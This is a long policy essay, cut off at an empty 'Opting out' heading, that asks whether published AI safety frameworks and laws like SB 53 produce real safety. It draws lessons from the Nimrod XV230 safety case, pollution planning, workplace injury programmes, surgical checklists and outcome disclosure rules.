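Haddon-Cave's investigation into the loss of a British military aircraft shows both gaps in one set of documents. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that it exploded six minutes after the first fire warning. All 14 people on board died.

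Fuel had most likely overflowed while the aircraft was refuelling and touched a very hot duct, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Enemy fire played no part. Engineers had created the danger in stages: they fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Defence Secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and after a two-year inquiry he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Much of it concerns the Nimrod's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British rules made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and Samadi notes that Google DeepMind's framework now calls for them when a model reaches a critical level of capability.

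The Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, explains how all three failed.

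BAE Systems compiled a list of hazards for the Nimrod aircraft and left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read them carefully. The team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 a duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have alerted everyone to the danger.

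Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. He adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. BAE Systems later apologised for failing to apply its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

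The ministry's team did not follow its own safety management plan, and the independent adviser did not read what it was advising on. Much of the work that was done had no effect on safety. The hazard list, the meetings and the signatures all existed, so an auditor with a checklist could have ticked every box. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases generally looked at the process and neglected the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

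Anyone who had opened the BAE Systems reports could have seen that the most dangerous hazard was unresolved. This is an argument for publishing such reports, because an outside reader might have noticed the problem. But a company that expected outside readers might have marked the hazards as closed without resolving them.

The people who should have read the reports were also busy cutting costs. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. A 1998 report had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people, and officials dismissed it as "crew-room level, emotive comment". A former senior officer told the review that by 2004 you had to be on top of your budget to get ahead. Safety teams at AI companies may face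 similar pressure over release dates.

Nimrod is one example, and it became famous because the aircraft crashed. Many worthless safety cases presumably describe equipment that never fails, and nobody investigates those. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. But he wanted them shorter, written in-house with the crews and engineers, and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

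### Can an empty promise become real?

Some scholars think critics condemn corporate hypocrisy too quickly. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013) that companies can change by announcing ideals they do not yet meet, because employees take the announcement seriously, critics quote it back, and managers have to explain why the company falls short. A gap between words and deeds could then be an early stage of improvement. Their argument is theoretical. Meyer and Rowan had earlier suggested something similar, that public displays of confidence commit staff to making things work behind the scenes.

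SB 53 makes it hard for developers to abandon a published framework, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to delete any goal the company might miss. Developers can partly avoid this problem by separating goals from commitments. Anthropic, for instance, now publishes roadmaps for future safety work in addition to reports on current risk.

Token offices can also gain real power. András Tilcsik, in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure for show. The agency hired people to run the procedure, some of whom believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it for real decisions. Something similar could happen at an AI company that hires safety specialists to satisfy a reporting law, if those specialists want to do the job properly. The Nimrod team had nobody like this, only a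 junior manager and contractors who wanted to finish.

Sociologists call closing the gap between policy and practice "recoupling". It can be painful, and it is only worthwhile if the policy is good. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school whose teachers had long worked much as they liked, despite official rules on accountability. When a new principal enforced the rules, the teachers lost routines they relied on and the school fell into turmoil.

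These studies show that empty structures can gain substance, but not how often they do, because both scholars chose places where it happened. Brandtner's *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, a broader comparison, offers some clue about the conditions. It compared what nonprofits in one American metropolitan area wrote on their websites with their answers to a survey, and found that professional staff and evaluation helped to prevent decoupling.

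### Signs that outsiders can check

A safety review is useful to an outsider only if it could have reached a different conclusion. Suppose 90 per cent of new models are safe enough to release, and a company's review approves every safe model but also 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. An announced approval should then raise an outsider's confidence that the model is safe from 90 per cent to only 90.5 per cent. If the review approved just 20 per cent of unsafe models, the approval should raise it to 97.8 per cent, even though the company's announcement could be identical in both cases.

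Outsiders rarely know these rates, but they can look at the company's record over time. A review of the stricter kind would reject about 8 per cent of models, so it would approve 20 in a row about 19 per cent of the time. A few releases without a rejection are therefore weak evidence that a review is lax. The stricter review would approve 50 in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, so a run that long should make people suspicious.

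| Question | Where to look | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has any report recorded a failed test or a broken commitment? | Past reports and framework updates | The company may admit only trivial failures |
| What happened to the problem afterwards? | The next report on the same safeguard | A new test or new wording can make it disappear |
| Has a finding ever delayed or restricted a release? | Release dates, limits on access, features held back | A company may blame safety for a delay with commercial causes |
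| Could the review have come out otherwise? | Whether the company published its danger threshold before testing | The threshold may lie beyond any likely result |
| Do the people who run the safeguard know the document? | Named contributors, public comments by staff, whistleblowers | Staff may fear for their jobs |
| Was the report written for this model? | A comparison with earlier reports and with rivals' | Some repetition makes reports easier to compare |
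| Does the worst danger get the most attention? | The balance of the risk summary | Redactions may hide the most important part |

What happens after a report records a failure matters as much as whether it records failures at all. The Nimrod safety case recorded many unresolved hazards, yet the aircraft kept flying. If a report admits a weakness in the biological filter, a later report should give a new test result for that weakness.

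Dates are especially useful because a company can't easily change them later. Samadi notes that Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety policy online, and that the 26 May 2026 version changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more, but an outsider can at least check whether the revision came before or after a model got close to the old threshold, and whether the new one is easier to stay under.

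It also matters who had the power to refuse to accept the risk. At OpenAI, according to Samadi, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk. Outsiders normally see only the decision. If a company published its advisers' objections and its reasons for overruling them, that would be strong evidence that the review was real, because a company whose review was only for show would have little reason to publish them.

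## Did rules that required safety plans and procedures work in other industries?

Such rules sometimes worked. For more than thirty years, governments have required factories, meat plants, employers and hospitals to write safety plans or report on set procedures, and researchers have counted the pollution, injuries and deaths that followed. American plants that had to plan for pollution prevention cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. California's compulsory injury prevention programmes seem to have prevented injuries only where inspectors checked more than the written document. The death rate barely changed when hospitals across Ontario adopted a surgical checklist that had roughly halved deaths in a pilot.

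### Planning to release fewer chemicals

In the early 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, a campaign group looked strong enough to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) recounts how industry negotiated a planning law to head off the ban. The Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires firms to trace how toxic chemicals move through their plants, write a plan for using less of them, and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify that each plan meets the act's criteria, but the act sets no targets and doesn't require firms to carry out their plans. SB 53 is stricter on this point, since it legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

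Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management‐based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants that had to plan with plants that didn't, using data on how releases changed over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the rules cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than the others did. They were also more likely to change their operations to create less pollution in the first place, which is the kind of change planning rules are meant to encourage.

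This is probably the best evidence that compulsory planning can improve results, and it comes from a large sample, but it has two weaknesses. First, states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those with strong environmental movements, such as Massachusetts, may have pressed plants to clean up in other ways too. Second, the release figures come from the plants themselves, through a public federal register called the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state prevention programmes, found that when a programme made it easier for regulators to monitor plants, reported releases could go up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Some of the fall that Bennear measured might therefore be in reported rather than actual releases. The second study also found significant reductions where states lowered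 the cost of preventing pollution.

Pollution planning had some advantages that other planning rules lack. A plant that buys 100 pounds less solvent can't release those 100 pounds, so buying less leads almost directly to less pollution. The plant also saves money on solvent. Managers already had a yearly figure for their releases, so they could see whether the plan was working. But the gains may fade, because a firm is likely to find its cheapest savings the first time it looks, which leaves less to find in the next plan.

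### Contaminated meat and chemical explosions

Food safety regulators turned to planning because their inspectors missed most bacteria. American law requires government inspectors to be in meat plants continuously, and for most of the twentieth century they checked carcasses by sight and smell. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). According to Coglianese and Lazer, a firm using HACCP draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It then picks the points where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and decides how often to check that limit and what to do if a check fails. A firm that cooks chicken might choose the oven as a control point and set a minimum temperature.

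Under HACCP, as under SB 53, the firm sets its own limits and doesn't need approval for its plan. But the department can read the plan and all the records behind it, take its own samples, and act against a firm that ships contaminated food. If contamination falls after such a rule, the plans, the sampling, and the inspectors in the building may each have contributed, so HACCP is a poor test of what planning achieves by itself. It is a better example of a planning rule backed by strong checks, which the American AI laws mostly lack.

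The planning rules closest in purpose to SB 53 concern chemical accidents. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress made chemical facilities list their hazardous substances, work out how a catastrophe might happen and write a plan to prevent it. It is very hard to establish whether such a rule prevents catastrophes, because they are so rare. American chemical facilities had over a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have ended as Bhopal did, according to Coglianese and Nash. Suppose there were exactly 12, and a planning rule cut the number to 6 in the next decade. If the rule had done nothing and the 18 accidents had fallen at random across the two decades, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of 6 or fewer in the second, so even a halving would be weak evidence that the rule worked.

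### Injury prevention programmes in California

Since July 1991 every employer in California has had to run a written injury and illness prevention programme, which includes surveying the workplace for hazards, fixing them, investigating injuries and training staff. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, so *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a RAND Corporation study, could compare injury rates before and after state inspections to test whether the rule made workplaces safer.

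Inspectors must check the programme at every safety inspection, and they cite the employer for a breach at about a quarter of them. RAND found that 80 per cent of these citations were only for having no written programme. Inspectors cited employers for neglecting specific duties, such as training or fixing hazards, in about 5 per cent of all inspections. After those inspections, the rate of recorded injuries fell by more than 20 per cent within two years. RAND found no such improvement after citations for only a missing written programme.

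The reason seems to be how inspectors did their job. Senior officials told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors often only asked whether the employer had a written programme. On two of the three measures the researchers used, employers whose only breach was a missing document had better safety records than employers with no breach, so a missing document was a poor guide to danger. Fines were also small. They averaged $125 for a breach of the rule, according to ISHN's *What’s so scary about I2P2?* (2012), an article in a trade magazine for safety managers. Mendeloff told the magazine that the safety effects were "real, but not very large".

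The 20 per cent fall in the injury rate may be a real effect, because the rate fell even after inspections that no accident had prompted. This makes it less likely that workplaces were simply returning to normal after an unusually bad year. But the improvement appeared in federal injury statistics, mostly for manufacturing sites with more than 40 employees, and not in the state's workers' compensation records, which had large gaps because employers faced no penalty for failing to file. California's workplace death rate did not improve relative to other states after 1991. The study also left out construction and agriculture, two of the most dangerous industries.

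A later study of construction found much more favourable results. CPWR's *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) compared injury rates between 1982 and 2008 and estimated that compulsory safety programmes cut injuries by 32 per cent where unions were weak. The effect shrank as unions grew stronger, perhaps because unions already press for the same precautions. But 32 per cent is nearly three times the 12 per cent that the federal safety agency predicted from a statewide rule, so states with compulsory programmes probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

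Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms a 5 per cent discount on their workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found no overall fall in injuries at the firms that joined, although injuries fell more at firms that complied well than at firms that complied poorly. They thought a real committee probably does prevent injuries, but that too few firms had one. Firms joined voluntarily, so a reward for certification can lead to empty compliance even without compulsion.

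Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that inspectors look beyond the written programme by asking managers, whenever they find a hazard, how the programme allowed it to appear. British inspectors do roughly this with the risk assessments that employers there must write. Similarly, if someone bypassed a frontier developer's biological filter, an official could ask which part of the developer's framework should have prevented it and why it didn't.

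### The surgical checklist

Surgery provides the clearest case of a procedure that worked in a trial and then disappointed in general use. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items that the surgical team goes through, such as confirming who the patient is. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues published a pilot study that compared deaths and complications in eight hospitals around the world before and after they adopted the checklist. The improvement was so large that Britain's National Health Service began introducing it nationwide within weeks.

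From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a surgical safety checklist. This was compulsory process reporting, and almost every hospital in the province adopted a checklist before or soon after it began. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals to compare three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist (109,341 in total) with three months after (106,370).

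| | Pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Death rate before and after | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8% |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Relative fall in complications | 36% | 1% |

Chance could explain the fall in deaths in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues also checked groups at higher risk, including older and emergency patients, and found no significant fall in any of them.

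#### Was the Ontario study too small?

The Ontario study by Urbach and colleagues covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to detect a near-halving of deaths like the one the checklist seemed to produce in the pilot, but it could have missed a modest fall. The margin of error on the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. A rough calculation from the same numbers suggests that the study had a good chance (four in five) of detecting a fall only if it was about 17 per cent or more. Urbach and colleagues argued that a lack of statistical power (too few operations to detect a real effect) could not explain why they had failed to reproduce the earlier results, but that is true only of large effects.

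The drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was small, but it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months of surgery in one province. The checklist may have prevented those deaths, or the rate may have fallen because surgery was improving generally. Urbach and colleagues point out that surgical results tend to improve over time, which makes the lack of a larger fall stronger evidence that the checklist had little effect.

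Ontario's safer mix of operations doesn't explain much of the gap. About 60 per cent of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes, so the checklist had few deaths to prevent. But among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 per cent, close to the pilot's 1.5 per cent. It fell to 1.58 per cent, again a fall of about 8 per cent.

#### Did Ontario's surgeons really use it?

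Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98 per cent in every later period. By 2013 almost all of the large community hospitals were reporting 99 or 100 per cent. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, and The Hospitalist reported his doubts under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). Haynes, Weiser and Berry, who had worked on the pilot, were among those who replied in the journal. The letters, published as *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Robblee, Weiser and colleagues, 2014), open with the point that the checklist exists to prevent communication errors, and they take up Leape's emphasis on diligence. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon washes his hands, without anyone communicating anything.

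Evidence from one Dutch hospital partly supports the critics. After the hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death fell by 77 per cent for patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall for the others. That drop is too large to be a credible estimate of the checklist's effect. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of the difference, since a team racing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form. Even so, the low completion rate shows how far use can fall short of a mandate, and it makes Ontario's 98 per cent hard to believe.

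The same checklist could have had a larger effect in the pilot for several reasons. Staff there knew that researchers were watching the results, and people often work more carefully under scrutiny. The other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, a consultant's newsletter, notes that the pilot's results improved even though teams did not complete every item, and that people still debate whether the checklist or a change in culture caused the improvement. If the change in culture caused it, a ministry can't get the same result by collecting completion rates.

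The pilot may also have overstated the checklist's benefit, because it had no control group to separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in those hospitals. Some of the thousands of hospitals that have adopted checklists will have improved by chance, and those are the ones likely to publish. Urbach and colleagues also tested whether keener hospitals benefit more, assuming that the keenest adopted first, and found no difference between early and late adopters. That counts against the simplest explanation, that the checklist works in hospitals that choose it and fails in hospitals that are required to use it. Most likely, the checklist has a smaller benefit than the pilot suggested, and Ontario lost part of it through careless use.

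Patients could not have settled this from Ontario's public figures, because nearly every hospital was at 99 or 100 per cent, whether or not its teams were talking to each other. Reports from frontier developers could be just as unhelpful for comparing companies if every company truthfully writes that outside experts tested its biological filter.

### Did hospitals with good process scores have fewer deaths?

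American hospitals report on procedures with much better evidence behind them. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, collected ten measures of how often hospitals gave recommended care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and published them on the Hospital Compare website. These included giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival and giving antibiotics promptly to pneumonia patients. Clinical studies had shown that these treatments help, so hospitals with high scores should have had fewer deaths.

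Rules that required procedures appear to have worked in hospitals, but the difference was small. *Relationship between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared the scores of 3,657 hospitals with their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Among heart attack patients, hospitals at the 75th percentile had 6 fewer deaths per 1,000 within 30 days than hospitals at the 25th, and 12 fewer within a year. The gap was 1 to 5 deaths per 1,000 for pneumonia and 1 or 2 for heart failure. The comparison covers only 2004, and the adjustment relied on administrative records. VA HSR&D, the health research service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, warned that such records may understate patients' other illnesses.

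A follow-up analysis, *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008), used clinical studies to estimate how many lives the measured treatments should save. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual gap in deaths between high-scoring and low-scoring hospitals was three times as large. So only about a third of the high scorers' advantage came from aspirin and the other measured drugs. The rest presumably came from things nobody scored, such as experienced nurses or quick diagnosis, which good hospitals also tend to have.

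When a score becomes a target, a poor hospital may raise its score by giving everyone aspirin. It then gets the third of the benefit that comes from aspirin, but may get none of the rest. Werner and colleagues said it was unclear whether improving the measured care would affect a hospital's other qualities. Something similar may apply to AI companies. A developer that paid outside biologists to attack its filter when no law expected it was probably careful in other ways too. Once every developer does this testing because it appears in their frameworks, reporting it is much weaker evidence that a company is careful.

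Werner and colleagues wanted hospitals to keep reporting their procedures, but with more procedures covered and measures of results added. In July 2007, Medicare began publishing death rates for heart attack and heart failure.

### What the successful rules had in common

Required steps had the clearest effect where following them led almost directly to the intended result, or where someone outside the organisation checked more than the paperwork.

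| Rule | How the step leads to the result | Who checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution planning | Chemicals that a plant doesn't use can't escape | A certified planner, at least in Massachusetts | Larger falls in toxic releases |
| California: have a written programme | Only if someone acts on it | State inspectors | No visible effect on injuries |
| California: train staff, fix hazards, investigate injuries | Removes causes of injury | State inspectors who asked further questions | Over 20% fewer injuries in two years |
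| Ontario's surgical checklist | Only if the team talks | The hospitals themselves | 8% fewer deaths, possibly by chance |
| Medicare's process scores | Proven treatments, each with a modest effect | The hospitals supplied the data | High scorers had slightly fewer deaths |

Inspection seems to matter most where a firm gains little from doing a required step well. A plant saves money by using less solvent, which may be why planning worked even though plants had no duty to follow their plans. Employers in California had less reason to act, and improvement came only after an inspector had identified a specific failing.

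Planning rules are also hardest to enforce in the industries that seem to need them most. In *Regulating Agencies*, Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020) reviewed the most cited research on several kinds of regulation. They concluded that planning rules suit industries whose firms differ widely, whose technology changes quickly and whose risks are poorly understood. Frontier AI fits this description. But when firms differ widely, a regulator struggles to tell which of them wrote their plans in good faith, so a firm can get away with treating its plan as paperwork. Carrigan and colleagues think such rules succeed only if firms commit to planning, and that regulators may also have to inspect those firms.

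Frontier developers are more like California's employers than the chemical plants. A better biological filter saves a developer no money, and it may annoy legitimate biologists by blocking their questions. Some steps that a developer might promise still lead quite directly to a safer model. If the outside biologists find a trick that beats the filter, the company can fix the weakness and ask them to try it again. Approval by a release committee does not make the filter work better, just as a written programme in California did not mend a broken machine. SB 53 provides no inspector to check how well a company carried out either step.

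## Did rules that required published results work in other industries?

Rules that required published results worked in at least two industries. American water suppliers broke health standards about a third less often once they had to report violations to their customers, and mines had fewer injuries once their owners had to include safety records in their financial reports. But when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, very ill patients did worse. New York City required employers to publish bias tests of their hiring software but let each employer decide whether the rule applied to it, and few have published anything.

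### Drinking water

In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require every community water supplier to produce a yearly report for its customers. The report lists any federal standard the supplier broke that year and explains the possible health effects. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide it on request, while larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

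These cut-offs help to separate the effect of the reports from other causes. Better treatment technology should help suppliers on both sides of a cut-off, so if violations fall further on the side with the stricter duty, the duty is the likely reason. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) applied this method to 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Having to mail the reports cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30 to 44 per cent. Severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

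Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, repeated the Massachusetts test on 46,900 suppliers across the country, using data from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier that had to publish its report with a similar one that didn't. Publication cut health violations by about 33 per cent, from about one every eight years to about one every twelve for an average supplier. The improvement lasted until at least 2001, when the data end.

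The two studies' findings differ on mailing, which had no reliable extra effect in the national data. The national result is also less certain for small suppliers, because when Baker and colleagues left out every supplier with more than 10,000 customers, they no longer detected an effect in one version of their analysis.

Customers probably had little to do with the improvement. They can't switch to another water supplier, and they drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would barely reduce sales. If angry customers had forced the change, violations should have fallen further in places where people were richer, better educated or more inclined to vote for environmental regulation, but Baker and colleagues found no consistent difference. The effect also showed up in violations from 1998, before the first reports came out in July 1999. Baker and colleagues think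 the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned to run their treatment better. Suppliers had already been reporting violations to the government for years, so the prospect of publication may have made managers pay attention.

The water reports had a big advantage over anything in SB 53, because federal law already set a limit for each contaminant and regulators could act on a breach. If a frontier developer published its biological filter's failure rate, readers would have no official limit to compare it with.

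### Mine safety in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could study the effect of putting existing information where investors would see it.

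Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. In a conference summary, they estimated that the disclosure rule cut both injuries and citations for safety breaches by about 11 per cent. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version of the paper covering 151 mine owners, in which injuries fell by 13 per cent.

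The similar fall in citations makes the fall in injuries more believable, because a mine might hide an injury but inspectors write the citations. There were also signs that productivity fell, as one would expect if miners were taking more time over safety. But other listed mine owners may have had reasons to improve besides the new rule, because an explosion in April 2010 had killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which a listed company owned.

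Share prices reacted when companies disclosed citations, so investors seem to have cared. They could easily overlook safety records in a government database. A developer's test results might likewise have more influence in a document its investors read than on its website.

### How outcome reports go wrong

Outcome reports can fail in four ways, and a frontier developer could repeat each of them with its biological filter.

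| Failure | Example | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Factories' figures for toxic releases | Count a partly blocked answer as blocked |
| Avoiding hard cases | Heart surgeons and very ill patients | Test the filter only against clumsy requests |
| Measuring the wrong outcome | Injury rates at BP's refineries | Report how rarely ordinary users see a dangerous answer, when the danger comes from a few experts |
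| Opting out | Bias audits in New York City | Decide that a model has not changed enough to need a new report |

#### Misreporting

Companies usually measure their own results, so they can improve a number by changing how they measure it. The Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register used in the studies of pollution planning, sets no limits on releases and relies on publicity to shame the worst polluters. Reported releases fell a great deal, but plants are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report a fall by switching to a formula that gives a lower estimate.

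In 2006, De Marchi and Hamilton compared the reported falls in toxic releases with readings from government air monitors, and the two did not always match. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites this study among several that found systematic evidence of false air pollution data, some of it from outside auditors. Part of the fall was probably real, but the register alone can't show how much.

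The water figures have problems too. Federal auditors estimated in 2011 that states passed on only 76 per cent of health violations to the national database. If states missed violations at random, the gaps would only make an effect harder to detect, but they could bias the estimate if reporting differed between large and small suppliers. Bennear had also found in 2009 that some suppliers in Massachusetts timed or chose their samples to avoid a violation. For example, if a rule allows bacteria in up to 5 per cent of samples, a supplier that finds them in 3 samples out of 50 is over the limit, at 6 per cent. If it then takes 20 more samples from clean taps, the rate falls to 4.3 per cent and it passes, although the water is the same. Baker and colleagues could not rule out this kind of sampling, because checking for it nationally would have meant reading paper records for more than 46,000 suppliers.

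Water suppliers might also have cut the violations that alarm customers most by adding more disinfectant, which kills microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. Violations for by-products did not rise, although the government regulated only one main group of them at the time.

#### Avoiding hard cases

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that restores blood flow to the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds of rate that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, because surgeons who took harder cases would otherwise have looked worse.

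But surgeons know things about their patients that no database records, and they can improve their death rates by turning some patients away. In a made-up example, a surgeon sees 100 fairly healthy patients and 100 very ill ones. Of the fairly healthy patients, 1 per cent die after the operation. Of the very ill patients, 6 per cent die after the operation, but 10 per cent would die without it.

| | Operates on everyone | Turns away 50 very ill patients |
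|---|---|---|
| Operations | 200 | 150 |
| Deaths after surgery | 7 | 4 |
| Published death rate | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Deaths among those turned away | 0 | 5 |
| Total deaths | 7 | 9 |

Turning away the sickest patients improves the surgeon's published record, but two more people die. Perfect adjustment for illness would remove most of the incentive to do this, but not all of it. Surgeons perform so few operations that a handful of unlucky deaths can put a good one at the bottom of the ranking, and operating on the sickest patients carries the most risk of that.

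Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, used national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to test whether surgeons were picking healthier patients. Surgeons can choose their patients for most bypass operations because these are planned, but hospitals have little choice about whom they admit in an emergency such as a heart attack. If surgeons were being selective, bypass patients in the two states should have become healthier while heart attack patients did not.

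Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were on average 3.7 to 5.3 per cent less ill than before, relative to those in other states. Illness was measured by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a group were no less ill than before. Surgeons did more bypass operations on heart attack patients, but all of the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital during the year before their heart attack.

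Patients who *had* been in hospital that year did clearly worse. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent, and their chance of another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 per cent. The death rate for all heart attack patients may have risen slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. Hospital spending rose by 3 to 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

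Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in care, but they mostly looked at patients who had the surgery, so they would miss anyone a surgeon had turned away. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, but other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions. Dranove and colleagues did find one benefit, that very ill heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, where care is probably better.

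The researchers found the harm because they followed everyone who might have needed the operation. A developer that chooses which attacks to test its filter against is in a similar position to the surgeons, and readers will learn little from its published failure rate unless they know which attacks it left out.

#### Measuring the wrong outcome

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. On the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of the company's American refineries and found material deficiencies in safety.

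BP had been tracking an outcome, its workers' injury rate, which had improved a lot. Porretto (2007) reports in *BP ignored big safety issues* that the panel concluded BP had taken this improvement as a sign that its refineries were also safe from leaks, fires and explosions. Engineers call that kind of safety "process safety", which is unrelated to process reporting. According to the US Department of Energy (2007), relying on injury rates gave BP a false sense of confidence.

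Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains. A company can prevent many of them with gloves, handrails and reminders, but these won't stop a faulty tank from overflowing. Unlike the surgeons' death rates, BP's figures were not distorted, but they measured these everyday injuries rather than the risk of a major accident. BP's managers misread the company's own figures, and there is no reason to think investors or journalists would have read them better.

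Counting explosions would not have helped much either, because a refinery with a 5 per cent chance of an explosion each year has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one. The Chemical Safety Board called on BP to use new safety indicators and improve its incident reporting. Useful indicators might include small leaks, which are outcomes, and overdue repairs, which concern process. A truthful report that a refinery was two years behind on its repairs would have worried a reader more than a falling injury rate.

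#### Opting out

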